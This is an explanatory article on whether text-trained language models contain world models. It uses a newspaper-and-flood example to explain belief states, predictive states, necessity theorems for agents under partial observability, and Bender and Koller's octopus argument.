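# Do Language Models Trained on Text Model the World or Only the Text?

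## Hidden states, observations and text prediction

A language model is a computer program that takes the opening of a document and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Developers train these programs on very large collections of writing, most of it about subjects other than writing, such as weather, chemistry or marriage. Computer scientists, linguists and philosophers disagree about whether a program that learns to predict text well enough contains a model of the things people write about or only a model of how people write.

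An ordinary case has the same structure. A woman knows a distant town only from its daily newspaper. After ten years of reading it, she can predict the next issue with some accuracy. After a week of rain, she expects a notice that the bridge is closed, and in the month before an election, she expects letters about parking. Her skill might rest on a picture of the town, with a river that rises and floods the bridge, or on knowing which notices tend to follow which. Either could serve equally well for predicting the next issue. Unlike a language model trained only on text, she has seen other rivers and bridges, and much of the dispute is about how much that difference matters.

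### The town and its newspaper

Control engineering and artificial intelligence share a mathematics of partly hidden systems, which has exact terms for her situation. The *latent state* is the condition of the world at a given time, which the observer does not see directly. Here, it is whether the river is in flood. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state for each present one. The *observation kernel* gives the probability of each observation for each latent state. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) writes the kernel as Ω(o|s), the probability of observing o when the state is s, and requires only that the probabilities for each s sum to one. In a small example from the paper, an agent with an unreliable sensor moves along a row of five positions. The sensor gives the true position with probability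 1 − p and the word FAIL with probability p.

*Partial observability* means that observations do not fully reveal the latent state. In the sensor example, this holds whenever p is above zero. In the extreme case, every state produces the same observation, so the observer learns nothing about the state from it.

The latent dynamics and the kernel together determine the *observation process*, the probability distribution over sequences of observations. In the newspaper example, this distribution gives the probability of every possible run of issues. Singh, James and Rudary (2012), in *Predictive State Representations*, treat this distribution as the dynamical system itself and hidden states as one of several ways to generate it. On this view, a complete account of everything the woman will read, with the right probabilities, need not mention a river.

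### Beliefs about the river, predictions about the paper

Suppose a flood lasts into the next day with probability 0.7, and a flood follows a normal day with probability 0.1. The editor prints a closure notice on 90 per cent of flood days and on 10 per cent of normal days, when workmen are repairing the bridge. Last night the reader put the probability of a flood at 0.5.

Her *belief state* is the probability distribution over latent states given everything she has observed so far. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, sets out the standard way to revise it, in two steps. She begins by moving the belief forward a day, before opening the paper. The chance of a flood today is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40. Then she opens the paper, finds a closure notice, and applies Bayes' rule, weighting each possibility by how probable it made the notice. Flood gets 0.40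 × 0.9 = 0.36 and normal gets 0.60 × 0.1 = 0.06. Dividing by the total of 0.42 gives a belief of 0.86 that the river is in flood. (Without a notice, the same sum would have given 0.07.) In symbols, if b(s) is the old belief and P(s′|s) the transition probability, the new belief in s′ is proportional to

Ω(o|s′) × Σₛ P(s′|s) b(s).

Given the transition probabilities and the kernel, she needs only the belief state to forecast. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) restates this as a standard result. A belief of 0.86 today implies a 0.61 chance of flood tomorrow, and so a 0.59 chance that tomorrow's issue carries a notice.

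She could also forecast the newspaper without thinking about the river. A *predictive state* is the set of probabilities of future observations, given the past and, for an agent that acts, its planned actions. Its definition doesn't involve latent states. In this town, the 0.59 chance of a notice tomorrow is enough, because it determines the chance of every later run of notices. A reader who had never heard of rivers could update that number by a fixed rule after each issue and forecast the newspaper exactly as well as she does by thinking about floods.

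Singh and his co-authors show how far this generalises. They imagine a table with a row for every possible past and a column for every possible future, where each entry is the probability of that future given that past. If some k of the columns are enough to compute all the others as weighted sums, the probabilities of those k futures make up the predictive state. A system with k hidden states never needs more than k such probabilities. The converse is false, and they cite a system, due to Jaeger, that needs three such probabilities but that no finite list of hidden states can reproduce. In *Practical Learning of Predictive State Representations*, Downey, Hefny and Gordon (2017) find such models attractive in practice because their parameters concern quantities that appear, with noise, in the data. The reader can check a predicted notice against the next issue, whereas she has no way to check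 her belief about the flood against the river itself.

A predictive state covers the whole future, so it may hold much more information than a forecast of the next observation. Suppose the town council has voted in secret either to repair the bridge or to demolish it, and will announce the decision in a month. Tomorrow's newspaper will be the same either way, so two readers with opposite beliefs about the vote will make the same forecast for tomorrow but different ones for next month. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that a belief state always determines the probabilities of the next observation, but different belief states can give the same probabilities.

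Whether the reader who carries only 0.59 has a model of the town depends partly on the meaning of *world model*, which is not settled. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) denies that a world model is "simply a predictor of pixels, tokens, or trajectories" and requires an internal model of the latent state, of how observations arise from it and of how actions change it. Zhu's definition is broader and includes any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and so supports understanding, prediction or decisions. A definition between these two fits the dispute about text. On this definition, a world model is information in a system from which one could predict the behaviour of the latent state. The woman who thinks about floods plainly has one. The other reader is a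 harder case, because that reader could not turn 0.59 back into 0.86, although anyone who also knew the flood and notice probabilities could. The difference matters for necessity theorems, such as the one in *General agents contain world models* (2025), which prove that any agent reaching a given level of performance must contain a model of its environment.

### What next-token prediction rewards

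A language model takes in text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. During training, it outputs a probability at each position for every token that might come next. The *loss* at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, which are the numbers inside it, to lower the average loss over all the training text.

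Under this rule, a model gets the lowest average penalty by outputting the true probabilities. Suppose that in the newspaper the words "the bridge is" continue with "closed" 60 per cent of the time and with "open" 40 per cent. A model that outputs 0.6 and 0.4 has an average penalty of 0.67. A model that outputs 0.9 and 0.1 averages 0.98, because it incurs a large penalty whenever the next word is "open". The difference, 0.31, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the second model's, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is zero only when the two are the same.

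A perfect predictor would therefore output, in every context, the true probability of each next token. Multiplying these along a document gives the probability of the document:

p(x₀, …, xₙ) = p(x₀) × p(x₁|x₀) × … × p(xₙ|x₀, …, xₙ₋₁).

So a perfect next-token predictor contains the distribution over whole texts, which is the observation process. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) calls this equivalence mathematically trivial, but notes that it holds only if one ignores the computation required. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that calling a language model "autocomplete" reveals no more about it than saying that people utter one word at a time reveals about them. They also point out that matching the distribution exactly would take a prohibitive amount of training data. Theorists still reason about a model that matches it exactly,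 as in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022), because such a model shows the most that could be learned from text.

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) hypothesizes that to predict the next token as well as possible, a transformer (the usual design of language model) must hold in its internal activations all the information from the past that helps predict the entire future, not only the next token. If so, a network reading the town's newspaper would have to retain a hint about the council's vote even if the hint didn't affect its next-token predictions until weeks later.

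The loss compares the model's output with the text, not with the town. If the editor prints a closure notice by mistake, a model that gave the notice a higher probability has a lower loss, even though the bridge is open. Kalai and his co-authors note that any large corpus contains errors and half-truths. A perfect predictor would reproduce them as often as people write them.

All this describes *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns the distribution of its data. Cheng and Cotterell (2026) observe in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* that the most capable language models are no longer trained on text alone, because developers then adjust them by reinforcement learning, in which the model's own outputs are scored, often by human judges. Leading systems in 2026 also receive images. A "text-only" model is therefore an idealisation, a pretrained model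 that has been given only text, and as much of it as the argument requires.

### The world and its authors as the hidden state

In text, the observations are the tokens. The latent state has to include both the world that people write about and the writers themselves. For a news story, that means what the reporter saw, how she interpreted it and what she wants her readers to think. Cheng and Cotterell base their account of communication on the writers' part of this state. In their account, a speaker in some context has an intended meaning and produces an utterance. A listener who shares the context recovers the meaning from the utterance and the context together, while a system trained on text alone has only the utterance. They borrow an example from Wittgenstein, in which a builder shouts "Slab!" to a workmate. The word refers to a slab, and the builder means that the workmate should bring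 it. A model could in principle hold a good deal of information about slabs and little about builders' intentions, or the reverse.

The transition probabilities then describe both how rivers behave and how a writer moves from one sentence to the next. The observation kernel includes grammar, reporting habits, tact, error and lying. Time also needs careful treatment, because the order of tokens is not the order of events. When someone reads an article about last week's flood, only their belief about the flood changes from word to word.

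Researchers often work with much simpler systems. Balcells and colleagues use hidden Markov models, which have a short list of latent states and fixed probabilities, as stand-ins for natural text. The experimenter then knows the correct belief state at every step. Nobody has a list of the latent states of the world, and language models aren't given its transition probabilities. The newspaper reader above was given the figures 0.7, 0.1 and 0.9, but a real reader has only back issues, and must work out from them how the town behaves, how the editor reports it, and what is happening there today.

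### Three claims about a trained model

Arguments about language models often run together three claims which can come apart.

One claim is that the system predicts text well. Its loss on unseen text measures this, but not how it makes the predictions. Balcells and colleagues caution that, in their own results, a model might reach a given accuracy by applying a rule of thumb to the last few tokens, without computing a belief state.

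Another is that the system's internal states carry information about the world, so that someone who could inspect them would learn something about the latent state. Researchers test this with a *probe*, a small model they train to read a given quantity from a network's internal activations. Carrying information can be easy. Tree rings carry information about past rainfall, and a shelf of old newspapers carries information about the river but predicts nothing. A world model also has to capture how the state changes.

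The remaining claim is that the internal states refer to the world. *Reference* is the relation between a word or internal state and the thing in the world it stands for. Few people would say that a tree ring is about a drought in the way that the word "drought" is. Accuracy does not determine reference either, since many philosophers hold that a reader who is wrong about a town's mayor, river and politics is still mistaken about that town and no other. Kim comes close to demanding reference by requiring a world model's latent state to stand in for a changing world and not only for a changing computation. However, Kim's proposed evaluation concerns what the state supports, such as prediction, planning and memory. In 2020 Bender and Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable and becomes skilled at predicting the messages on it, and they denied that it thereby learns what the messages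 mean. Recovering the height of a river from a network's activations is evidence that the network carries information about the river, but Bender and Koller could accept that finding and still ask what makes those activations about the river.

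## What the necessity theorems prove when the state is hidden

Whether a system that performs well enough must carry information about the world is a separate question from reference. Necessity theorems address it from an agent's performance alone, whatever its design or training. The best-known recent example concerns an agent that sees the whole state of its environment. A language model doesn't, and neither does a reader who knows a town only from its newspaper. In 2026 two authors extended the theorem to agents that don't see the whole state. They reached different conclusions, mainly because one judges the agent by what happens in the world and the other by what the agent observes.

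### An agent that sees everything

In *General agents contain world models*, Jonathan Richens and three co-authors at Google DeepMind consider an environment with a finite list of states. At each step the agent sees the present state exactly and picks one of at least two actions. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action. These transition probabilities don't change, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The agent chooses its actions without randomness. Richens and his co-authors define a world model as an estimate of every transition probability, with a known limit on its error. Someone with such an estimate could simulate the environment, which a representation of the present state alone would not allow.

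The agent receives goals, the simplest of which is to be in a given state now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can chain simpler goals together, so that the agent must achieve one before it starts on the next, and the *depth* of a goal is the length of its longest chain. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as a maintenance robot either repairing a machine or finding an engineer. An agent's *regret* is how far its success rate falls short of the best achievable rate, here as a fraction of that best rate. If the best policy achieves a goal 80 per cent of the time and the agent achieves it 72 per cent of the time, the agent's regret is 10 per cent. The theorem assumes that the agent's regret is at most δ on every goal up to depth n.

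To see how such an agent's choices reveal a transition probability, suppose it operates a sluice gate on the town's river. Opening the gate during a flood ends the flood by the next day with probability 0.7. An outsider who wants to learn this probability gives the agent a goal with two branches. If the agent begins by pressing a left-hand button, then the next ten times it opens the gate during a flood, the flood must end at most k times. If it begins with the right-hand button, the flood must end more than k times. (In the proof, the buttons are two of the agent's ordinary actions.) The agent cannot change the odds on each opening, so the only choice that affects its chance of success is which button it presses.

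When k is 6, the chance of more than six successes in ten openings is 0.65, so a perfect agent presses the right-hand button. When k is 7, the chance of more than seven is 0.38, so it presses the left. The outsider tries every k from 0 to 10, finds that the agent switches at 7, and infers that the probability of success on each opening is between about 0.65 and 0.74. A goal with a hundred openings would narrow the range.

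Imperfect agents blur the switch. If δ is 40 per cent, the agent may press the wrong button at k = 7, because 0.38 is more than 60 per cent of 0.62. It can't afford to do so at 6 or 8, where the two branches are further apart. Theorem 1 turns this reasoning into a bound. If P is the true transition probability and P̂ the outsider's estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.7 and δ = 10 per cent, the error is at most about 0.07 at depth 100 and 0.02 at depth 1,000. The bound is weak for rare events. When a transition has a probability of one in a thousand, the bound at depth 100 is nearly five times that probability, so the agent could treat the transition as impossible.

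The proof uses only n goals of this form, but each is complicated to write out, because "at most six successes in ten" covers every order in which the successes could come. Cifuentes shows that an outsider can use much simpler goals that offer just two sequences. In the sluice example, the agent would rather try for three successes in a row (0.34) than a single failure (0.30), and for a single failure than four successes in a row (0.24). Those two choices alone place the probability of success between 0.68 and 0.72.

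Richens and colleagues also tested agents that broke their assumption. They trained the agents on records of random moves in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely on some goals at every depth, but the average error of the recovered model still fell in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. A low average regret therefore seems to be enough in practice, at least in an environment this small.

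Agents with only immediate goals, which must come true directly after the first action, are exempt. Theorem 2 shows that even a perfect record on such goals puts no limits on the transition probabilities. The operator who wants the flood over by tomorrow needs to know only that opening the gate is more likely to work than leaving it shut. The operator would act the same way whether the chances were 0.7 and 0.3 or 0.2 and 0.1.

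Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem of 1970 has a similar slogan, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. Richens and his colleagues object that the "model" in that theorem could be a policy that takes the same action in every state. Their own theorem avoids this problem because the outsider recovers the environment's actual dynamics. The policy encodes a world model in the sense that someone could compute one from it, but they don't claim that the agent plans with this model, and they draw no deeper conclusion about what the agent knows. They also state that the proof covers only fully observed environments, and that it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about latent variables to be as flexible without seeing them.

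### Success the agent never sees

Now suppose the sluice operator works in a windowless room and has only an unreliable gauge to go by. Cifuentes extends the theorem to this case in two steps.

He first allows the agent to act at random. Such an agent could answer every two-branch goal by tossing a coin, and its regret would never exceed 50 per cent because it would pick the better branch half the time. He therefore requires δ to be below one half. The agent must then favour the likelier branch whenever the two are far enough apart, and the outsider's error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

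His Theorem 3 gives the same guarantee for an agent that sees only observations, whatever the observation kernel. It holds even if the operator's gauge always shows the same reading, so such an operator must still "know" how floods behave. Cifuentes calls the result somewhat counterintuitive.

It holds because his goals refer to true states. The goal is that the river goes down at most k times in ten openings during a flood, whether or not the operator can tell that there is a flood. Eyesight doesn't help with this, because after pressing a button the operator can act at random forever. In a finite environment where every state is reachable, random actions will eventually open the gate during a flood ten times. Each time, the flood ends with probability 0.7, and because there is no deadline, the delay doesn't lower the chance of success. The best achievable success rate is therefore the same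 as for an operator who sees everything, and the observation kernel cancels out of the calculation. Only the first decision, which button to press, affects the success rate, and to get it right reliably the operator must press the button that is more likely to succeed under the true transition probability.

Under partial observability, acting at random is sometimes better than following any rule that always gives the same action for the same observation. In one of Cifuentes's examples, two states look identical, and the agent must take one action in the first and a different action in the second to reach a third state. Such a rule never gets the agent there, but acting at random eventually does, with probability 1.

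Cifuentes points out that an agent of this kind can achieve a goal without ever learning that it has. He adds that the theorem might fail if slow success counted for less than fast success. His most important concession is that an agent can be optimal on goals about observations, such as "the gauge reads normal tomorrow", without knowing the underlying world. If every state produces the same observation, the best policy doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody could infer them from it. He leaves open which transitions an outsider could recover in less extreme cases.

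The theorem also assumes that the agent is competent, without explaining how it could become so. When all states look alike, observation alone would not teach the operator to press the right button. Either a designer would have to build in the probabilities, or someone would have to tell the operator after each attempt whether it had succeeded. That feedback would depend on the true state, so it would be a second gauge.

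### Bets on the next issue

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) takes up the case that Cifuentes set aside, and judges the agent by what it observes. When an agent sees only an observation, its chance of success is an average over the latent states consistent with that observation. Different latent dynamics can produce the same averages, and hence the same observable behaviour, so low regret no longer determines the transition probabilities.

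Nayebi replaces goals with bets. A *test* is a planned sequence of actions and an event in the observations that follow, such as a closure notice in at least one of the next three issues. (A newspaper reader can't affect the contents, so the actions make no difference.) The agent bets for or against the event and wins if it is right. If the event has a probability of 0.9 given everything observed so far, betting for it wins 90 per cent of the time and betting against it wins 10 per cent.

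Theorem 2 in Nayebi's paper assumes a limit δ on regret, averaged over many histories and tests, where Richens and his co-authors needed a limit on every goal. Suppose that a share q of these tests are not close calls, in that the event's probability differs from one half by at least γ. Then on those tests the agent's average chance of betting the wrong way is at most

δ / (q × c), where c = 4γ / (1 + 2γ).

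For example, if half the tests have probabilities above 0.75 or below 0.25 and average regret is at most 2 per cent, the agent bets the wrong way on those tests at most 6 per cent of the time. The tests must also include enough likely events and enough unlikely ones. Otherwise an agent with no model of anything could do well by always betting "yes".

Winning such bets does not require knowing the exact probabilities. Nayebi's Proposition 1 shows this with an example that can be restated with newspapers. In each of two towns, the newspaper's first issue is blank, and the later issues either all have the headline "closed" or all have the headline "open". The chance of "closed" is 0.6 in one town and 0.9 in the other. A reader who has seen only the blank issue should bet the same way in both towns, for any event that includes an unbroken run of "closed" and against any other event. An outsider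 therefore can't tell from even a perfect record of bets whether the chance of "closed" is 0.6 or 0.9.

Theorem 3 addresses this by varying the odds. The agent chooses between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Suppose the reader from the flooding town, who puts the chance of a notice tomorrow at 0.59, is offered ten lotteries with chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. She prefers betting on the notice to the first six lotteries and prefers the lottery in the other four cases, so the outsider estimates her probability at 0.6. With K lotteries and an average regret of δ, the average squared error of the estimates is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²). For a perfect agent and ten lotteries, the typical error is at most 0.05. A single lottery with a chance of one half is the same as the original bet and shows only whether the probability is above or below one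 half.

Nayebi can also recover the rule for updating these probabilities from an agent with low regret on threshold bets (Theorem 4). The theorem further assumes that a finite list of predictions is enough to compute all the others, and that each new observation changes the list by a fixed linear rule. An outsider could use the recovered rule to simulate how the newspaper continues.

Theorem 5 links an agent's regret to its memory. Suppose the latest word in two articles is the same, but one article began with a burst riverbank and the other with a village fête. Some events, such as the word "flooded" appearing in the next paragraph, are likely after the first opening and unlikely after the second. An agent whose memory does not distinguish the two articles makes the same bet in both cases, and so loses in one. If the probability of such an event is at least 0.8 after one opening and at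 most 0.2 after the other, and the agent's memory confuses such articles in a fifth of the test cases, its average regret is at least 7.5 per cent.

The outsider recovers a predictive state and, in the linear case, the rule by which it changes, but not the latent states, the probabilities of moving between them or the observation kernel. Nayebi uses "predictive world model" for any mechanism that determines the probabilities of the tests. This is weaker than a world model that could be used to predict the latent state. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) sets a higher standard. It requires a good model to recover all the information about the state that observations provide, and to simulate futures that follow the environment's dynamics. An agent could have no regret on Nayebi's bets and still not meet this standard. Nayebi remarks that no theorem of this type can show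 that an agent must draw distinctions that its goals never test.

### Instructions in words, with the table in full view

One theorem appears to deal with language directly. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* that an agent which achieves "language-conditioned intents" must contain a partial world model. An intent is the intended result of an action such as picking up the orange block. An *affordance* is a combination of state and action in which the action has roughly its intended result. For example, a robot can pick up the block when its gripper is next to it, but not from across the room. The recovered model is partial because it covers only the combinations that the agent can use.

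The theorem still applies to an agent that sometimes exceeds its limit on regret. Suppose the limit is 10 per cent, the agent exceeds it on at most 5 per cent of tasks, and n is 100. The formula then gives less than a 3 per cent chance that the estimate of a transition probability is wrong by more than about 0.11.

The agent in this theorem, however, observes the state. Its policy takes the state as an input, its tasks consist of states to reach and actions to take, and the proof follows the one for the fully observed case. The agent's instructions are given in language. In the experiments, a text-only language model receives a written description of the blocks on a simulated table. A sentence or two can give everything relevant about a few coloured blocks, so the description omits little of the state. The result doesn't extend to an agent that knows the table only from reports that may be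 incomplete or false.

The experiments also address a different question from the theorem. The researchers prompted a language model to predict the next state rather than extracting a model from an agent's choices. A search through possible moves worked better when limited to moves that the language model listed as feasible. With three blocks and a limit of four simulated attempts, the restricted search reached a rewarding arrangement after 2.75 attempts on average, while the unrestricted search never did.

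### Predictors that make no choices

During pretraining, a language model only assigns probabilities, with no goals to choose between and no bets to place. The relevant necessity result for such a system is older and comes from computational mechanics, the study of patterns in random sequences.

The method groups possible pasts that give the same probabilities for the future. Each group is a *causal state*. For the flooding town, two runs of back issues belong to the same causal state if both lead to a 0.59 chance of a notice tomorrow. Shalizi (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved with James Crutchfield that the causal states predict the future as well as any use of the past can, and that they are the smallest set of states that does so. *What Is a Macrostate* gives the same result in a form that shows the necessity more clearly. Apart from cases with zero probability, any other grouping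 that predicts equally well only subdivides the causal states. A predictor that fails to distinguish two pasts from different causal states must therefore lose accuracy somewhere.

One could therefore work out the causal state, and with the right rule the whole predictive state, from whatever a perfect predictor retains about the past. The result doesn't specify what form that information takes. *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* notes that a process generally has many sets of states that predict it perfectly, among which the causal states need the least memory. The predictor could retain a belief about the river or a complete copy of every back issue. The second possibility matters for transformers because they can look back at all the text in their context. Having that text available meets the memory requirement in both this result and Nayebi's Theorem 5, though the transformer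 must still compute the right probabilities from it.

The name "causal state" can mislead when part of the system is hidden. According to *Causal blankets* (2020), causal states are guaranteed to support claims about what would have happened under different conditions only if we observe the whole system. Otherwise, they are just the states with the greatest predictive power.

### One reporter and two worlds

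A small example shows how much a predictive state can leave out. In world A, it rains on half of all days, and the town's only reporter truthfully writes "rain" or "dry". In world B, it rains on 80 per cent of days. Its only reporter writes "rain" on 62.5 per cent of the rainy days and "dry" on all other days. In both worlds, each day is independent of the rest.

Since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, the word "rain" appears on half of all days in both newspapers. In each paper, the reports look like a series of fair coin flips, so no number of back issues would help anyone tell which world the paper came from, even though the weather in the two worlds is different.

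| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rain on any day | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Chance that tomorrow's report is "rain" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that it rained, given the report "rain" | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that it rained, given the report "dry" | 0 | 0.6 |
| Best bet on the weather after "dry" | no rain | rain |

The 0.6 comes from Bayes' rule. In world B, 30 per cent of days are rainy but reported as "dry", and 20 per cent are dry and reported as such, so three in every five "dry" reports are false.

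Bets on future reports have the same odds in both worlds, so an agent can bet on them optimally in both without changing its behaviour. Bets on the weather have different odds in A and B, but an agent that receives only the text must act the same way in both, because its input is the same. Suppose that after a report of "dry" it bets on rain with probability x. Its regret is x in world A, where betting on rain always loses. In world B its regret is (1 − x)/3, because betting against rain wins 40 per cent of the time and betting on rain wins 60 per cent. The larger of the two regrets is smallest at x = 0.25, where both are 25 per cent, so no agent that relies on the text alone can stay below 25 per cent in both worlds.

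The goals in Cifuentes's theorem separate the worlds more sharply. In a simplified version, the left-hand button wins if at most six of the next ten days are rainy, and the right-hand button wins if more than six are. In world A the left-hand button wins with probability 0.83, and in world B the right-hand button wins with probability 0.88. An agent that satisfies the theorem's assumptions must press different buttons in the two worlds, but it cannot learn from the newspaper which to press. It might still choose correctly in world A by assuming from the start that reporters tell the truth. An outsider could then recover the chance of rain from the agent's choices, but the agent would have got it from that assumption, not from the text.

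The causal states show the loss most clearly. Because the days are independent, every past gives the same probabilities for the future, so there is only one causal state. A perfect predictor of this newspaper can therefore forget each report as soon as it has read it, even though in world A the report establishes what the weather was. The case is deliberately extreme. If weather persisted from day to day, remembering it would help a predictor, and several reporters can make it possible to distinguish worlds that look the same through one.

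### What counts as the state for a language model

To apply these theorems to a language model, one has to decide what the state is. One option is the text so far. The model sees all of it, so the environment is fully observed and the theorem of Richens and his co-authors could apply. But a growing text never returns to an earlier version of itself, so to meet the theorem's conditions, one has to define the state as a fixed number of recent tokens. Also, if only the model is writing, its actions are tokens and each action just adds one token to the text, so the transition rule that an outsider would recover is trivial.

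When someone else writes the replies, the theorem implies that a language model that could reliably steer long conversations towards given sentences would have to contain an accurate model of how its correspondents respond. This holds only if their replies depend on nothing but the recent text. If a correspondent looks at the sky before answering, the reply also depends on the hidden state, and the theorem doesn't apply. When its conditions are met, the theorem establishes a model of text, made up of the probabilities that one stretch of writing follows another.

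The theorem isn't needed to recover a plain next-token predictor's estimate of how the text will continue, because the model outputs the probabilities directly. For the same reason, the exemption for agents with only immediate goals doesn't cover such a model, even though it looks just one token ahead. That exemption concerns agents that reveal only the action they prefer.

The other option is to count the world as the state and the text as observations of it. The theorems' guarantee then depends on how success is measured. Pretraining scores a model on how well it predicts the text. In that setting, Nayebi's theorems and the causal-state result guarantee at most a predictive state. In the single-reporter example, a predictive state doesn't determine whether the chance of rain is 0.5 or 0.8, or any higher figure if the reporter is suitably unreliable.

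Success could instead depend on the world. A developer might ask the model about the weather and score its answers against a rain gauge. If the model had low regret on enough questions of the kind that Cifuentes uses, it would have to contain the true probabilities of rain. In that case, though, the gauge would have been a source of information about the weather through the scores, and the model would no longer have learned from the newspaper alone. A human judge who scores the answers after reading the same newspaper would add nothing of this sort. (Interventions, in which the model changes something in the world and learns the result, raise further issues.)

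All these results set minimum requirements, but a trained network may well contain more than it needs for its task. Experimenters have looked for belief states inside transformers, which would sometimes contain more than prediction requires. A real newspaper is also far richer than a sequence of coin tosses. Tracking the river may take less computation than any other way of predicting what the town's paper will print. The theorems don't address this possibility because none of them considers how much computation a prediction takes.

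## The octopus argument that text alone teaches only form

Necessity theorems set a minimum for what a good predictor must contain, whereas the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue for an upper limit. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), published in 2020, they claim that a system trained only on the form of language has, in principle, no way to learn its meaning. Bender told Quanta Magazine (2025) that she was tired of repeating the same argument on Twitter when Koller suggested settling it with a peer-reviewed paper. She said the paper did not end the argument.

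### Form, intent and meaning

Bender and Koller use *form* to mean any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth and hands. A *communicative intent* is what a speaker wants to achieve with an utterance, which may be to convey a fact, to get something done or just to be sociable. The intent concerns something outside language, such as the window that someone wants opened when they say "Open the window!" It can also concern something abstract, like a bank account, or something that exists only in the speaker's imagination.

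*Meaning* is the relation M ⊆ E × I between form and intent, where E is the set of expressions and I the set of intents. Each pair (e, i) in M matches an expression e with an intent i it can evoke. To *understand* e is to recover i from it. People do this with the help of *conventional meaning*, the part of an expression's meaning that stays the same in every context. A second relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs expressions with their conventional meanings, the members of S. The paper leaves open what conventional meanings are, but requires them to have an interpretation, such as a way of testing a sentence for truth against a model of the world.

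A listener therefore needs more than the language. In one example, a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", and the listener has to work out from the situation that this means posing with a hand tucked inside the coat.

The paper describes conversation as a projection of intents into form, which is roughly what an observation kernel does. It also separates intent from truth. If an editor prints a false notice that the bridge is closed, a reader can understand exactly what the editor meant and still be wrong about the bridge.

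### The cable, the catapult and the bear

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph along an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot visit the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. Over time it learns to predict accurately how B will reply to A. It notices that certain words occur in similar contexts, and may treat them as roughly interchangeable. It has never seen the things that A and B discuss, so if someone laid a coconut, a rope and a nail in front of it, it could not tell which one the word "coconut" refers to.

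One day the octopus gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Bender and Koller ask whether A will notice. They call this a weak form of the Turing test because A has no reason to doubt that she is talking to a person. In the standard test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart.

The octopus may well go undetected as long as A sends small talk, because such messages are mostly social and a reply only has to be coherent.

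Then A invents a coconut catapult. She sends B detailed instructions for building one and asks how it went and what B would improve. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it couldn't build a catapult even if it had the materials. It answers "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that when A wrote about ropes and nails. A may accept this as a meaningful reply, but the paper argues that she would do so only by supplying the intent behind it herself. People who write English usually have an intent, so she would assume that this writer has one too.

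Finally, a bear chases A. She grabs a couple of sticks and asks B how to make a weapon out of them. To answer, the octopus would have to match words accurately to real things, and also reason and invent. It would fail the test at this point.

### Java without outputs

In a second example, Bender and Koller take the meaning of a Java program to be the function from its inputs to its outputs, which they can do because programming languages are designed to be unambiguous. Suppose a developer trains a language model on all the well-formed Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model gets no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs. The developer then asks it to run a program and give the result. In a parallel example for English, the model gets large amounts of text and many photographs, with nothing to link the two, and has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping.

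They agree that both tests are ridiculous, and say that this is the point. Someone who knows what Java means can run Java code, but the model cannot because its training data leave out what the code does.

Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, short pieces of code that state what another piece should return for a given input. For example, a test might state that add(3, 5) should equal 8. The paper concedes that a system could learn the meaning of Java from such tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them, which would amount to partial grounding. That condition seems unnecessary, because a next-token predictor is trained to predict the 8 like any other token. A model that computes what the function returns will give that token a higher probability, and so have a lower loss, without anyone designing it to recognise unit tests.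 Java is a favourable case, however, because programmers can write down a program's outputs as text, whereas nobody can put a physical object such as a coconut in the training data.

### The argument in steps

The reasoning can be set out as follows.

1. Meaning relates expressions to something outside language, either a communicative intent or an interpretation.
2. A language model learns only from form.
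3. Form alone does not carry enough information to settle which intents and interpretations go with which expressions.
4. No system can learn a relation that its data leave unsettled.
5. So a language model cannot learn meaning.
6. People keep forming new intents about a changing world, and only a system that has learned meaning can keep responding to them sensibly.
7. So a language model will fail a sufficiently sensitive test.

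Premise 2 limits the argument to systems that have only ever predicted strings. Bender and Koller exempt a model further trained on reading-comprehension questions, because those datasets mark how one text relates to another. By the same reasoning, a chat assistant tuned with human ratings probably falls outside the argument too. Even plain web text blurs the boundary. Writers often put "tl;dr" before a summary, and a user can get a summary from a language model by adding the same letters. Bender and Koller acknowledge that declaring such a cue to stand for a relation between texts might already go beyond pure form.

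The paper supports premise 3 mainly with the thought experiments, but it also cites research on children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Infants learning English picked up Mandarin speech sounds from short sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. This is good evidence that children need other people to learn a language. It is weaker evidence about what form contains, because the children didn't learn even when television supplied pictures as well as words, so the obstacle may be how infants learn.

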